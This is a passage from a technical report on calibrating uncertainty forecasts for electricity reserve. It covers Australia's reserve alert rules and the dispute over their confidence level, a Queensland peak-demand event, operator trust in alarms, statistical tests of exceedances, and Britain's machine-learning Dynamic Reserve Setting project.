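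A penalty for uncertainty helps only if the model assigns high uncertainty to its unreliable predictions. If it underestimates the standard deviation of its predictions for some actions, the optimiser will favour those actions too. Testing the model on past data may not reveal the problem, because those data contain another controller's choices. Luo and colleagues warn that a model that predicts well for the old controller's actions may not do so for the new one's.

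The most direct remedy is to calibrate on the actions the controller would choose. Zhang's threshold does this, since it uses the uncertainty score of the AI system's own action at each moment. The decision-based calibration described in the previous section does the same for schedules. Either calibration has to be repeated after the model is retrained or its objective changes.

Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on the latest results. If the program chose an action because of an overoptimistic prediction, the actual result entered the next day's training data and made the same mistake less likely. This works where mistakes do little harm, such as letting a cooling plant run slightly too warm for an hour. But a transmission operator cannot overload a major line just to improve a model.

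On a transmission grid, it is safer to run a full power-flow calculation on the chosen action before carrying it out. The calculation takes milliseconds on a test grid of 118 nodes and does not share the learned model's errors. If the action fails this check, the controller can try the next best one. The calculation still depends on forecasts of demand and wind, so the action also needs a margin for forecast errors.

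## How human operators use uncertainty estimates

Most power systems leave the hardest decisions to people, who need to know when a forecast is too uncertain to rely on. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), the system operator for the country's eastern and southern states, follows a published rule for declaring a "lack of reserve" (LOR) when a region's spare capacity looks too small. That decision depends partly on the Forecast Uncertainty Measure (FUM), an estimate in megawatts of how far spare capacity could fall below AEMO's forecast.

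### How Australia calculates the measure

For each half-hour, AEMO forecasts how much more electricity a region could obtain than it will need. AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) define this surplus for the mainland regions as

$$RXS=C+IS+SS-D .$$

Here $C$ is the available capacity of the power stations and batteries that AEMO schedules, $IS$ is the most that neighbouring regions could send, $SS$ is the forecast output of large wind and solar farms, and $D$ is the demand that these sources must meet. Rooftop solar panels reduce $D$, as they do in Britain. Tasmania's formula omits $IS$, because a network limit that forces the island to export would otherwise produce meaningless errors.

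The forecast error is the forecast surplus minus the actual one, so a positive error means the region had less to spare than expected. The FUM is the 95% quantile of this error under the expected conditions. If the FUM is 650 MW, the surplus has a 95% chance of falling short of its forecast by no more than 650 MW. AEMO measures the error in the total surplus, so the data reflect any tendency of wind, solar and demand errors to occur together. This avoids the problem described earlier of combining separate forecasts.

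AEMO then compares the forecast reserve with the FUM and with the largest credible failures, such as the loss of a big generator or an interconnector. The table lists the three alert levels.

| Level | AEMO forecasts it if reserve is | AEMO declares it as an actual condition when |
|---|---|---|
| LOR1 | Below the larger of the FUM and the two largest failures combined | Losing both sources, one after the other, would force it to disconnect customers |
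| LOR2 | Below the larger of the FUM and the largest failure | Losing the largest source would force it to disconnect customers |
| LOR3 | Zero or less | It is disconnecting customers because reserve has run out |

Every declaration alerts the market, which gives generators a reason to offer more capacity. LOR2 also allows AEMO to use emergency reserves, which it buys through the Reliability and Emergency Reserve Trader (RERT). According to WattClarity's *A case study into reserve uncertainty during peak demand events in the NEM*, AEMO can start the short-notice version of the scheme only if it forecasts LOR2 or LOR3 at least three hours ahead. AEMO can also direct plants to run, and consumers then pay compensation to the owners.

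In an invented example, a region has 9,800 MW of scheduled capacity, 700 MW available from its neighbours and 900 MW of wind and solar output, and expects demand of 10,800 MW. The forecast reserve is therefore 600 MW. The FUM is 650 MW and the largest possible single failure is 500 MW. The LOR2 threshold is the larger of these two, 650 MW. The reserve is below it, so AEMO forecasts LOR2. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, there is about a 6% chance that they alone will use up the reserve.

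Without the FUM, the threshold would be 500 MW and the same evening would reach only LOR1. If the FUM were 1,000 MW, it would set both thresholds, and a region could go straight from no alert to LOR2.

Taking the larger of the two numbers does not account for a power station failing on an evening when the forecast is also wrong. In the example, the loss of the 500 MW source would leave 100 MW, and the chance that the forecast error exceeds 100 MW is about 40%. Belgium's method, described earlier, accounts for both at once by combining outages and forecast errors in one distribution. AEMO's rule is easier to explain to the companies that receive the alerts, but the alert level does not correspond to a single probability of disconnecting customers.

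### Limits on the measure

AEMO assesses reserves about a week ahead but uses the FUM only for the next 72 hours. After that it sets the measure to zero, although forecasts that far ahead are less accurate. Alerts for later days therefore depend on the possible failures and the central forecast. An LOR2 alert can appear for a half-hour when it comes within 72 hours, even if the forecast for it has not changed.

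Within the 72 hours, AEMO caps the measure in case its systems malfunction. In Queensland, the cap rises from 747 MW half an hour ahead to 1,294 MW a day ahead and 1,579 MW three days ahead. New South Wales has a similar cap half an hour ahead but a much higher one, 2,652 MW, three days ahead.

Other limits restrict how much the measure can change between successive calculations for the same half-hour. For Queensland, it can rise by at most 12 MW per calculation once the half-hour is 18 hours away or less, and it can fall by up to 90 MW per calculation in the last six hours. If AEMO recalculated every half-hour, the measure could rise by only 72 MW in three hours. These limits stop a software fault from setting off an alert, but they would also slow the response to a real increase in uncertainty, such as when a storm changes course.

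Staff still make the final decision. AEMO may choose not to declare an alert if the forecast is clearly wrong because of a software problem, or if the shortage is clearly brief and normal dispatch will resolve it. It must then publish a notice explaining why.

### From a Bayesian network to quantile regression

AEMO's first guidelines took effect in February 2018. They calculated the FUM with a Bayesian belief network, a model that represents quantities as nodes in a diagram and uses arrows to show which ones affect others. Each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of the nodes that point to it. (This is a different method from the Bayesian neural networks described earlier.)

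The network divided each quantity into ranges, such as 0 to 12°C for the temperature at Adelaide Airport. Given the current conditions, it calculated the probability that the forecast error would fall in each range, and AEMO added these probabilities up from the smallest error until the total passed the chosen confidence level. The precision of the result therefore depended on the width of the ranges. For forecasts six hours ahead, AEMO gave typical values of about 200 MW for a forecast made at 10 pm and 300 MW for one made at 10 am.

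AEMO trained the network on forecasts from July 2011 to August 2017 and tested which conditions changed the error distribution most. It kept the forecasts of temperature, solar irradiance and the output of large wind and solar farms, along with the current error in the demand forecast and the current mix of coal, gas and hydro generation. It rejected the electricity price, rain, humidity, wind speed and the difference between suppliers' temperature forecasts. The last rejection is surprising because disagreement between forecasts is often a useful sign of uncertainty, but a single temperature difference may be too crude a measure of that disagreement.

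In May 2024, AEMO decided to replace the network with quantile regression, which predicts the 95% quantile directly. The change took effect on 26 June. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) gives operational risk as the main reason, because the old model ran on software from an outside supplier. The new model runs on AEMO's own systems. Its inputs are the same five conditions plus a timestamp, so it can learn patterns by hour, day of the week and season. AEMO plans to retrain it every three months, typically on the latest five years of data.

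The timestamp made the average FUM lower at night and higher during the day, especially in summer. This makes sense because solar output is uncertain only when the sun is up. AEMO's consultation report describes slightly improved results, but its guidelines explain that the timestamp brought the results closer to those of the old network. Matching the old model helps make the transition smooth, but it does not show that either model is calibrated.

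The February draft of AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) also compared how many half-hours in 2023 each model would have placed in forecast LOR2. That comparison matters to companies that must respond to the alerts, but to check calibration, AEMO would have to count how often the actual error exceeded the FUM, which should happen in one half-hour out of twenty.

### The dispute over the 95% level

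Three organisations responded to the consultation: Shell Energy, the Clean Energy Council, and the Energy Users Association of Australia. All three supported the new model but asked AEMO to lower the confidence level from 95% to 50%. They argued that 95% was too conservative and produced false LOR declarations, which could lead AEMO to call on emergency reserves unnecessarily. They also pointed out that other parts of the market process use a 50% forecast, which gives equal weight to forecasting too high and too low.

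The proposal would set the FUM at the 50% quantile of the forecast error, which is the median. If forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, the median is zero. The largest failure would then set the LOR2 threshold in nearly every half-hour, as if AEMO had abolished the FUM. In the invented example, the alert would drop from LOR2 to LOR1. A 50% level is reasonable for a central forecast, but a margin is meant to cover the errors around that forecast.

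Under the $c/v$ rule from the section on reserves, if emergency measures would prevent a shortage, a 95% level makes sense when the shortage would cost 20 times as much as the measures, and a 50% level when it would cost twice as much. Disconnecting customers is usually very expensive, which favours a high level, but a lower level could be better when AEMO would activate an expensive reserve contract for a small possible shortage. A single level cannot reflect these differences. The guidelines allow AEMO to vary the level by region and lead time, but they currently use 95% for all of them.

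Unnecessary alerts are also weaker evidence against the 95% level than they may seem. If no power station fails, the FUM is calibrated and the forecast reserve exactly equals it, reserve will run out in only one case in twenty, so the other 19 alerts will look like false alarms. Generators also respond to some alerts by offering more capacity, which prevents the shortage. Critics would have a stronger case if errors exceeded the FUM much less than 5% of the time, or if responding to the alerts cost more than the shortages they prevented.

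The Clean Energy Council's submission to AEMO, *Reserve level declaration guidelines*, uses February 2024 as an example. None of the actual LOR2s that AEMO declared that month was caused by a lack of generation. AEMO did declare one in Victoria on 13 February after a major grid disturbance, but its forecasts had given no warning of it. The council also criticised a demand forecast that turned out to be much too high. If demand forecasts are regularly too high, it would be better to correct them than to lower the confidence level, because lowering it would also remove protection on days when the forecast is too low.

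AEMO kept the 95% level. It called the change of model urgent and postponed the question to a wider review of its short-term reserve assessment.

### The wider review

AEMO began the wider project in 2019. Its *ST PASA Replacement* explains that the existing tools date from a time when large thermal power stations dominated the market. The tools cannot accurately model batteries and virtual power plants, and they poorly represent how regions share reserves.

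The project also considered new ways to include uncertainty. AEMO's *Stakeholder workshop 4 uncertainty margins*, from 2022, rejected simulating many random futures because the calculations would take too long for daily operation, and preferred adding a consistently chosen uncertainty margin to each input. According to the slides, the 95% quantile of the total generation error is smaller than the sum of the 95% quantiles for each fuel type, as in the earlier example of ten wind farms. Adding up separate 95% margins would therefore produce more alerts than a 95% target requires.

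The confidence level came up again in the final consultation. In May 2026, the Justice and Equity Centre's *ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026) argued that some LOR2 declarations had proved unnecessary and had cost consumers a lot of money, though it gives no figures. The centre, which speaks for consumers, accepted that avoidable payments and disconnected customers are unequal risks. It asked AEMO first to remove bias from its forecasts and then to set the alerts as close to "risk-neutral" as possible. A risk-neutral operator, in the economist's sense, minimises the average cost, so if shortages are much more expensive than false alarms, the best level can still be 95% or higher rather than 50%.

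In April 2026, AEMO published a draft report, a draft guideline and an initial report on tests of the new method using past data. It scheduled the consultation to finish in July 2026. AEMO's *Consultation on ST PASA replacement project reserve level declaration guidelines* (2026) lists the drafts but gives no final decision on the confidence level.

### Queensland on 22 January 2024

*Managing Reserve Uncertainty in High-DER Power Systems During Peak Demand Events* (Lee and Lane, 2025) studies a day when uncertainty affected a decision about emergency reserves. Demand in Queensland passed 11 GW for the first time and exceeded the previous record by 8.6%, the largest such increase in any Australian region in more than two decades. AEMO was still using the Bayesian network. The times below come from Lee's summary for WattClarity.

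| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:20 | Apparent temperature at Brisbane's Archerfield Airport reaches 42.5°C |
| 14:26 | AEMO forecasts LOR2 for the evening, with a reserve requirement of 631 MW |
| 16:00 | AEMO downgrades the forecast to LOR1 |
| 16:00–16:30 | Clouds cross Brisbane and rooftop solar output falls at more than 1,500 MW an hour |
| About 16:20 | Demand levels off as a utility reduces customers' air conditioning and parts of the local network fail |
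| 18:30 | Spare generation falls to 425 MW |

AEMO applied the alert rule in its 14:26 notice, forecasting LOR2 because it expected less than 631 MW of reserve that evening. By 16:00 the forecast had improved to LOR1. Lee does not say whether the 631 MW came from the FUM or from the largest possible failure. The 425 MW left at 18:30 was well below the 631 MW requirement, although the two figures may not count imports in the same way.

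AEMO never began negotiating for emergency reserves. The UQ Gas and Energy Transition Research Centre's *New study highlights reserve uncertainties during peak demand events in the NEM* (2025) attributes this to the early downgrade, which it links to forecasts that were too low. The three-hour rule probably mattered too. AEMO needed a qualifying forecast by 15:30 to have emergency reserves for 18:30. It had one from 14:26 but did not start negotiations before the deadline, and by the time it cancelled the LOR2 forecast, it was too late to obtain short-notice reserves for 18:30.

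For the hour from 16:00, demand forecasts were up to 750 MW too low even one hour ahead, an error above the 99th percentile for the summer. A calibrated 95% measure is not designed to cover an error that rare, so the event illustrates the small risk that remains at that level and does not show that the FUM was miscalibrated. A 50% level would have given even less protection.

The FUM's inputs also included little information about the main cause. AEMO cannot see most rooftop solar output in real time and noticed the fall only as an increase in demand. The FUM uses a solar forecast for one reference weather station in each region, which is a poor guide to when a band of cloud will cross a city with hundreds of thousands of solar panels. Lee notes that the FUM may not be suited to sudden late changes of this kind.

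Unfamiliar weather may have contributed. Queensland's summers from 2019 to 2023 had been milder, and WattClarity cites some evidence that AEMO was moving to machine-learning demand forecasts around this time. A model trained mainly on those summers would have had few examples of days like 22 January. The new FUM model could have a similar weakness, because five years of training data may contain only one or two extreme summers. AEMO can use data back to 2012 if it needs to.

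Customers were also lucky. The utility's programme reduced air-conditioning demand by up to 280 MW, and without it the margin at 18:30 could have been as low as 145 MW. Faults on local networks also cut power to more than 40,000 properties. These outages did not count as deliberate disconnections, but they reduced demand when supply was tight.

One possible response is to make an alert harder to cancel than to issue. AEMO could, for example, keep an LOR2 forecast in place until the expected reserve exceeds the threshold by a set amount. This would have kept the warning active for longer in Queensland, but it would also have led to more unnecessary alerts on other days.

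### AI assistants that ask for help

An AI program that recommends actions on the grid could warn its operator when a recommendation is highly uncertain. If it warns too often, the operator will have no time to deal with the warnings. A handover rule like the one Zhang tested, which triggered the fallback in most episodes, would be impractical if the fallback were a person.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) built this limit into a competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust*. Contestants submitted programs that ran a simulated transmission grid and could send an alarm when they had little confidence in their own actions. Each alarm used part of an "attention budget", which represented the operator's limited time and recovered gradually. The score combined the cost of running the grid with the relevance of the alarms. A good alarm identified the part of the grid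 in trouble and came early enough before a failure for a person to act, but not so early that it was no use.

The alarm budget determines which quantile of past uncertainty to use as the alarm threshold. If a program makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and is allowed three alarms a day, it can flag only about 1% of its decisions, so its threshold should be the 99% quantile. But difficult moments tend to cluster, and a program that followed only this rule could use up its whole budget early in a storm. It also has to estimate whether a worse moment is likely to come before the budget recovers.

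No operator received the alarms during the competition. After sending an alarm, the program continued without human help, and the alarm affected only its score. The competition therefore tested whether programs can predict their own imminent failures, but not whether an operator with an hour's warning could prevent them or whether three alarms a day is a reasonable number.

Experience with real operators suggests that their attention is limited. As described earlier, staff made little use of Swissgrid's program while it only gave advice, and Google's operators found it too laborious to carry out their system's recommendations by hand. In their accounts, neither company reports how a stated level of confidence affected operators' decisions.

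### Do stated probabilities improve decisions?

The best experimental evidence comes from weather forecasting. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked volunteers to play the manager of a road-maintenance company. Each night, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a larger penalty for ice. Some also received an uncertainty estimate, advice on whether to salt, or both.

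The choice has the same structure as the $c/v$ rule. If the penalty is six times the cost of salting, for instance, salting lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of ice is above about 17%. The manager cannot tell from a temperature forecast just above freezing whether that chance is 10% or 40%.

Volunteers with uncertainty estimates made better decisions overall. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecast more. When forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act, but the estimates reduced this reluctance. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with an uncertainty estimate gave the best results.

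An LOR2 notice resembles the advice in this experiment because both give a category based on a threshold. AEMO also publishes the expected reserve and the thresholds, but a reader cannot tell from those numbers how likely a shortage is. If grid operators and traders behave like the volunteers, adding a probability to the notice would help them. They may behave differently, since they have years of training, share decisions with colleagues and answer for the consequences.

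### False alarms and over-reliance

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used the same road-salting task in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* to study false alarms. People were less likely to follow advice that had produced more false alarms, and their decisions got worse. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

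For the Australian dispute, this suggests that lowering the confidence level slightly would do little to restore trust in the alerts. Someone told that the chance of a shortage is 10% has less reason to feel misled when none occurs. The comparison is loose, however, because an LOR2 alert can have large financial consequences even for companies that understand the probability.

False alarms can also distract people from other work. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave students a tracking task and an automated aid that warned of faults in a separate system. An aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than one prone to missing faults. The false alarms made students respond less readily to warnings and rely less on the aid when it was silent. A missed fault can do far more harm on a power grid than in a laboratory, so this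 result does not by itself justify a less sensitive alarm.

Operators can also rely too much on an aid that is nearly always right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those with the aid missed more events when it failed to flag them. Some also followed its wrong advice even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An operator who has watched a reserve tool succeed for months could make the same mistakes on an afternoon like the one in Queensland, when the forecast improved just before conditions got worse.

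Showing operators the AI system's confidence may not be enough to improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that people relied on a model more when it was confident, but their decisions with the model did not become more accurate. When the model was unsure, people could often do no better themselves, because they found the same cases difficult.

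Grid operators sometimes know more than the model. Staff at a power station may have phoned to report a fault, or a satellite image may show cloud approaching a city. A low-confidence warning from the model is most useful in those cases, if it comes early enough for the operator to start a generator or buy reserve.

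## Testing calibration in operation

An operator can check a model's calibration only against a record of outcomes. A careful operator builds that record in stages before letting the model set reserve levels.

### From historical test to live use

There are four stages:

1. Train the model on past data and test it on a later period.
2. Run the model alongside the existing method without acting on its output. Engineers call this shadow running.
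3. Compare the results with acceptance limits fixed beforehand.
4. Put the model into use, keep counting its misses and retrain it as the grid changes.

The first stage works best with an expanding window. An analyst might train the model on data from 2018 and 2019 and test it on the first three months of 2020. The analyst then adds those months to the training data, retrains the model, and tests it on the next three. Each test uses only information the operator would have had at the time. The procedure also tests regular retraining, which matters because no version of a model stays in service for long.

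Shadow running can reveal faults that historical tests miss. Analysts clean the data for historical tests, but a live model must handle late weather forecasts and broken data feeds, like those behind some of NESO's forecast errors in July 2026.

The acceptance limits should cover the amount of reserve as well as the number of misses. Fixing the limits in advance makes it harder to explain away a poor result.

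### Are there too many misses?

An exceedance is a half-hour in which the error is larger than the stated quantile, so an operator holding exactly the recommended reserve would have had a shortfall.

Even a calibrated model seldom produces exactly the expected number of exceedances. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for Verifying the Accuracy of Risk Measurement Models*, proposed a test for banks that also suits reserve. If a model should have an exceedance with probability $p$ and has $N$ of them in $T$ half-hours, the test statistic is

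$$LR_{\text{count}}=2\left[N\ln\frac{N/T}{p}+(T-N)\ln\frac{1-N/T}{1-p}\right].$$

The statistic is zero when the observed share equals $p$ and grows as the share moves further from $p$. If the model is calibrated and exceedances are independent, the statistic is above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

With a 99.7% target, a year of 17,520 half-hours should contain about 53 exceedances, and the model passes if the count is from 40 to 67. The test is not very sensitive, since a model with a true exceedance rate of 0.4%, a third above the intended 0.3%, would still pass in nearly two years out of five.

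### Do the misses cluster?

Fifty-three exceedances spread over a year are easier to manage than 53 in one week, but the Kupiec test treats them alike. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, added a test of whether one exceedance makes another more likely in the next period. Let $n_{01}$ be the number of times an exceedance follows a half-hour without one, $n_{11}$ the number of times it follows another exceedance, and $n_{00}$ and $n_{10}$ the matching counts for half-hours that end without an exceedance. The test compares two rates:

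$$\pi_{01}=\frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}},\qquad \pi_{11}=\frac{n_{11}}{n_{10}+n_{11}}.$$

If exceedances are independent, both should be close to the overall rate $\pi$. The statistic is

$$LR_{\text{cluster}}=2\left[n_{01}\ln\frac{\pi_{01}}{\pi}+n_{00}\ln\frac{1-\pi_{01}}{1-\pi}+n_{11}\ln\frac{\pi_{11}}{\pi}+n_{10}\ln\frac{1-\pi_{11}}{1-\pi}\right],$$

again with a limit of 3.84. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of the number and the clustering, with a limit of 5.99.

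Suppose a model has exactly 53 exceedances in a year, but 30 of them directly follow another exceedance. It easily passes the Kupiec test but fails Christoffersen's test by a huge margin, with a clustering statistic of about 297. Two exceedances that directly follow others would be enough to fail Christoffersen's test.

Such a failure does not always mean that the forecast is bad. A day-ahead model gets no feedback during the day, so a weather front that arrives early will cause exceedances in several half-hours in a row, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. An operator can instead count days with at least one exceedance and test whether such days follow each other. For a forecast made the previous morning, comparing days that are two apart is fairer, because the forecaster has not yet seen most of the errors from the day in between.

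### Britain's Dynamic Reserve Setting project

In 2021, NESO, then called National Grid ESO, began a project with the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, to set reserve using machine learning. The existing method used lookup tables that staff updated twice a year, when the clocks changed. The main upward requirement in those tables depended only on the time of day and whether it was a weekend (National Grid ESO, *ESO Reserve Reform*, 2024). A separate table covered wind.

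*Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the new system. It had 24 models, one for each lead time from 1 to 24 hours. Each model used gradient-boosted trees to predict a quantile directly. By 11 am each day, the models had to recommend reserve for every half-hour from 5 am the next morning to 5 am the morning after, so the team used only data available before 11 am.

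The reserve target was the 99.7% quantile of the total error. For upward reserve, the main components of this total are how far demand exceeded its forecast, how far wind farms fell short of theirs, how much less power came through the cables to other countries, and how much spare capacity other plants had lost since the forecast. These errors are added for each half-hour, so a surplus in one can offset a deficit in another.

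Preparing the data took two-thirds of the project's time, according to National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2022). Some records used Greenwich Mean Time and others local time, and some demand forecasts were missing for lead times above 18 hours.

The team then compared the four-hour model with the operator's figures for the existing method.

| | Existing method | New model |
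|---|---|---|
| Half-hours with too little reserve | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Average shortfall | 774 MW | 397 MW |
| Largest shortfall | 4,406 MW | 1,490 MW |
| Average reserve recommended | 3,536 MW | 3,546 MW |

(The existing method's average shortfall is 774 MW in the text of the report but 744 MW in one of its tables. The stated difference of 347 MW fits the lower figure.)

The new model recommended almost the same amount of reserve on average, so it did not avoid shortfalls simply by recommending more. But Evans and colleagues warn that the comparison is not direct, because the two methods had different targets. The team had redefined the error to exclude, for instance, changes caused by the operator's deliberate trades with a plant or cable, which were not mistakes. A new definition can change the number of shortfalls even if the recommended reserve stays the same. Ten of the existing method's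 worst occasions fell in the test data. The new model had a single shortfall on these, of 16 MW, but the errors it had to cover were also very different from those in the operator's own analysis. A fair comparison would test both methods against the same errors.

### Does 0.43% meet a 0.3% target?

The new model's exceedance rate of 0.43% can also be tested against its own target of 0.3%. The data ran from January 2018 to September 2021, and the team set aside a quarter of the days for testing, or about 16,400 half-hours. The target rate would give about 49 exceedances over those days, and the model had about 71. If exceedances were independent, the standard deviation would be 7, so the excess of 22 is about three standard deviations. The Kupiec statistic is about 8.4, which a calibrated model would reach about once in 270 tests.

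The exceedances were probably far from independent. Evans and colleagues found that the error in one half-hour very strongly predicts the error in the next, and many of the ten largest shortfalls were next to each other. If exceedances came in runs of four, the standard deviation would double to 14 and the excess would be only about one and a half standard deviations. The four-hour model may therefore be close to calibrated.

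The evidence against the 24-hour model is stronger. In one split of the data, it had exceedances in 0.71% of half-hours, or about 117 where 49 were expected. Even if exceedances come in runs of four, that is nearly five standard deviations too many. A neural network trained for comparison did no better, at 0.77%. This matters because an operator that buys reserve a day ahead needs forecasts at the longer lead times.

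### Why randomly chosen test days flatter a model

The team chose the test days at random, so most had training days on either side. A model tested on a Wednesday in August 2021 had probably trained on the Tuesday or the Thursday, with similar weather and the same wind farms. The lockdown of spring 2020 changed electricity use abruptly, but a model trained on most of the lockdown would predict the remaining days without much trouble. A model in service in March 2020 would have had no lockdown days to train on.

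The existing method's shortfalls became more common from 2018 to 2021, while the new model's did not. Evans and colleagues point out that the new model was trained on days from the whole period, which the existing method probably was not. The stable results are therefore weak evidence of how well the new model would perform if conditions changed.

### One in 365 half-hours is not one event a year

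The project aimed for a risk of 1 in 365 for each half-hour. That allows 48 exceedances a year, which could be 48 isolated half-hours, 12 two-hour events or one whole day of shortage. The operator measures its own risk appetite in events, so Evans and colleagues recommended further work to find the matching quantile.

The difference is large. If a typical event lasts two hours, one event a year means only four exceedances, and the model would have to target the 99.98% quantile. The project's entire dataset would contain about 15 exceedances of that quantile, from roughly four events, which is far too few to train a model, let alone test it.

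### What control-room engineers see

Each recommendation comes with an explanation based on SHAP. SHAP starts from a baseline, roughly the model's average output, and assigns each input a share of the difference between that baseline and the recommendation. An input's share is the average change in the output when that input's value becomes known, taken over the different orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

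For 18:30 on 2 June 2021, the baseline was 3,553 MW and the model recommended 3,995 MW. The forecast for small wind farms on local networks added 473 MW, an expected change in wind speed added 93 MW, and the variation in wind across the country added 89 MW. The time of day subtracted 114 MW, and the remaining inputs together subtracted about 99 MW.

National Grid ESO compares an ordinary spring day with a stormy day. At midday on the ordinary day, the model recommended about 350 MW more than the baseline. At the same time on the stormy day, it recommended about 700 MW more, mainly because the wind was strong and gusty. By half past seven in the evening, its recommendation was about 650 MW below the baseline on the ordinary day and about 50 MW below it on the stormy day.

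These explanations help an engineer notice a faulty input, such as an obviously wrong wind forecast. But they describe only the model's arithmetic, and would look just as reasonable if every recommendation were 500 MW too low. Kalair (2024) adds in *Dynamic Reserve Setting* that nobody can isolate the exact influence of a single input, because many inputs overlap. For example, season, temperature and time of day all carry information about solar output.

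The 2022 version saved its explanations as web pages because the data work had left no time to build a dashboard. The project had one by July 2023. National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) describes how users choose a model, a time horizon and an accepted chance of shortfall, then see the recommended reserve and the reasons for it. They can also change the reserve and see how the risk changes, according to Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*. This display is more useful than a single recommended number, but the risk it shows is only as reliable as the model's calibration.

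The operator reported that the engineers liked the explanations. Their views were hard to get, however, because they worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* notes that the project eventually relied on one control engineer who had moved to an office team but still worked one shift a week.

### Results on later data

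By 2023 the project had replaced random test days with an expanding window, and the 24 models with a few for particular purposes, including one for six hours ahead and others that run at set times the day before. National Grid ESO reported that the new models recommended 380 MW less upward reserve than the existing method and about the same downward reserve.

Kalair tested three of these models for upward reserve, each with a target of shortfalls in 0.3% of half-hours. The six-hour model fell short in 0.6%, the model run at 8 am the day before in 0.8% and the one run at 11 am in 1.1%. At 1.1%, an operator would have about 193 half-hours of shortfall a year instead of 53. The three models for downward reserve also missed the target but did better, at 0.5% to 0.6%.

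The tests also measured how much reserve each model saved compared with an equivalent static one. Kalair tested whether adding new data sources helped. In most cases, the model received the actual values, which nobody would know in advance, so the results show how much a perfect forecast of each quantity could contribute. The table gives the results for the model run at 11 am.

| Extra information | Half-hours with too little reserve | Average reserve saved |
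|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 541 MW |
| Carbon intensity of generation | 2.1% | 882 MW |
| Imbalance between supply and demand | 0.9% | 425 MW |
| Generation mix, from the operator's public data | 0.6% | 273 MW |
| Generation mix, from the project's own data | 0.5% | 388 MW |
| European weather | 0.5% | 12 MW |

Most of the larger savings came with more shortfalls. Using European weather data brought the shortfall rate down to 0.5% but removed nearly all of the saving. Using the project's own data on the generation mix gave the same shortfall rate and saved 388 MW, so some of the saving remains when the shortfall rate is closer to the target.

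A saving in megawatts is therefore hard to interpret without the shortfall rate. In the 2022 tests, lowering the target from 99.7% to 99% cut the four-hour model's average reserve recommendation from 3,958 to 2,929 MW. Unless the static model also fell short in 1.1% of half-hours, part of the 541 MW saving came from accepting more risk.

An operator could correct this miscalibration without a new model. If a 99.7% target produces 1.1% exceedances on later data, the operator can raise the stated target until the observed rate is about 0.3%, or apply a conformal correction. The operator can then check the result on data from an even later period.

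### From shadow running to daily auctions

NESO planned to run the tool in parallel with the existing one for up to a year before adopting it. The tool then entered use through Balancing Reserve, a new product that NESO buys in a daily auction. The first auction took place in March 2024. NESO planned to increase its purchases in three steps, starting with a flat 400 MW in each direction, then buying a larger fixed amount that varied over the day, and finally following the model's full recommendation. The gradual increase limited the harm that a bad recommendation could do at the start, when the control room could still rely on its older ways of securing reserve.

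The model now regularly helps set the auction volumes. National Grid ESO's *Balancing Reserve Requirements Medium term forecast* describes longer-range figures from the same system that leave out detailed wind and solar forecasts. The day-ahead figures include those forecasts, and NESO's *Balancing Reserve Auction Requirement Forecast* (2024) lists daily updates. In its 2026 markets roadmap, NESO lists Balancing Reserve among its main ways to secure reserve.

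There is less evidence on calibration in service. NESO's *Regional Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2025) credits the national model with saving hundreds of megawatts in each half-hour, but gives no shortfall rate. After the results on later data, an outsider would most want to see that rate.

The regional project addresses a different weakness, which is that a national model treats reserve in Scotland and Kent as equivalent. A plant in Scotland can't help the south if the lines between them are already full. The new models predict the reserve each region needs, using national inputs and local ones such as temperature and demand errors. By June 2025 the team had prepared the data and was adapting the training. The £700,000 project finished in January 2026, though NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* lists no final report among its documents. NESO plans to consult on buying reserve by location in 2027.

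With regional models, the operator also has to decide whether its risk appetite applies to each region or to the whole country, which is similar to choosing between single and joint chance constraints.

### Monitoring after launch

A simple monitor counts exceedances over a moving window. A calibrated 99.7% model should have about 13 in 90 days. If exceedances were independent, an alarm set at 21 exceedances would go off by mistake in 2.5% of such windows and would detect a doubling of the true rate about six times in seven. Because exceedances cluster, a single storm could also trigger the alarm, so staff would have to check whether the excess came from one event or many.

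Lower quantiles give an earlier warning. The same 90 days should contain 432 exceedances of the 90% quantile, enough to show a moderate change. This check supplements the tail count but can't replace it.

Monitors can also watch the inputs. The British project produced code to detect drift in inputs and errors, and software to retrain the models. A change in the inputs shows up before any shortfall occurs, but it may be harmless, as Zhang found with unfamiliar conditions on local networks.

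Methods that widen the intervals after each miss can keep the exceedance rate near its target even as the underlying model gets worse. Operators who use these methods should therefore track the interval width, or the average reserve, as well as the number of misses.

### Rare events need more years than anyone has

Common exceedances are easy to count. AEMO's measure has a 95% target, so a year should contain 876 exceedances. An operator that accepts one event a year has very few to count. If it sees three events in three years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every five years to almost three a year.

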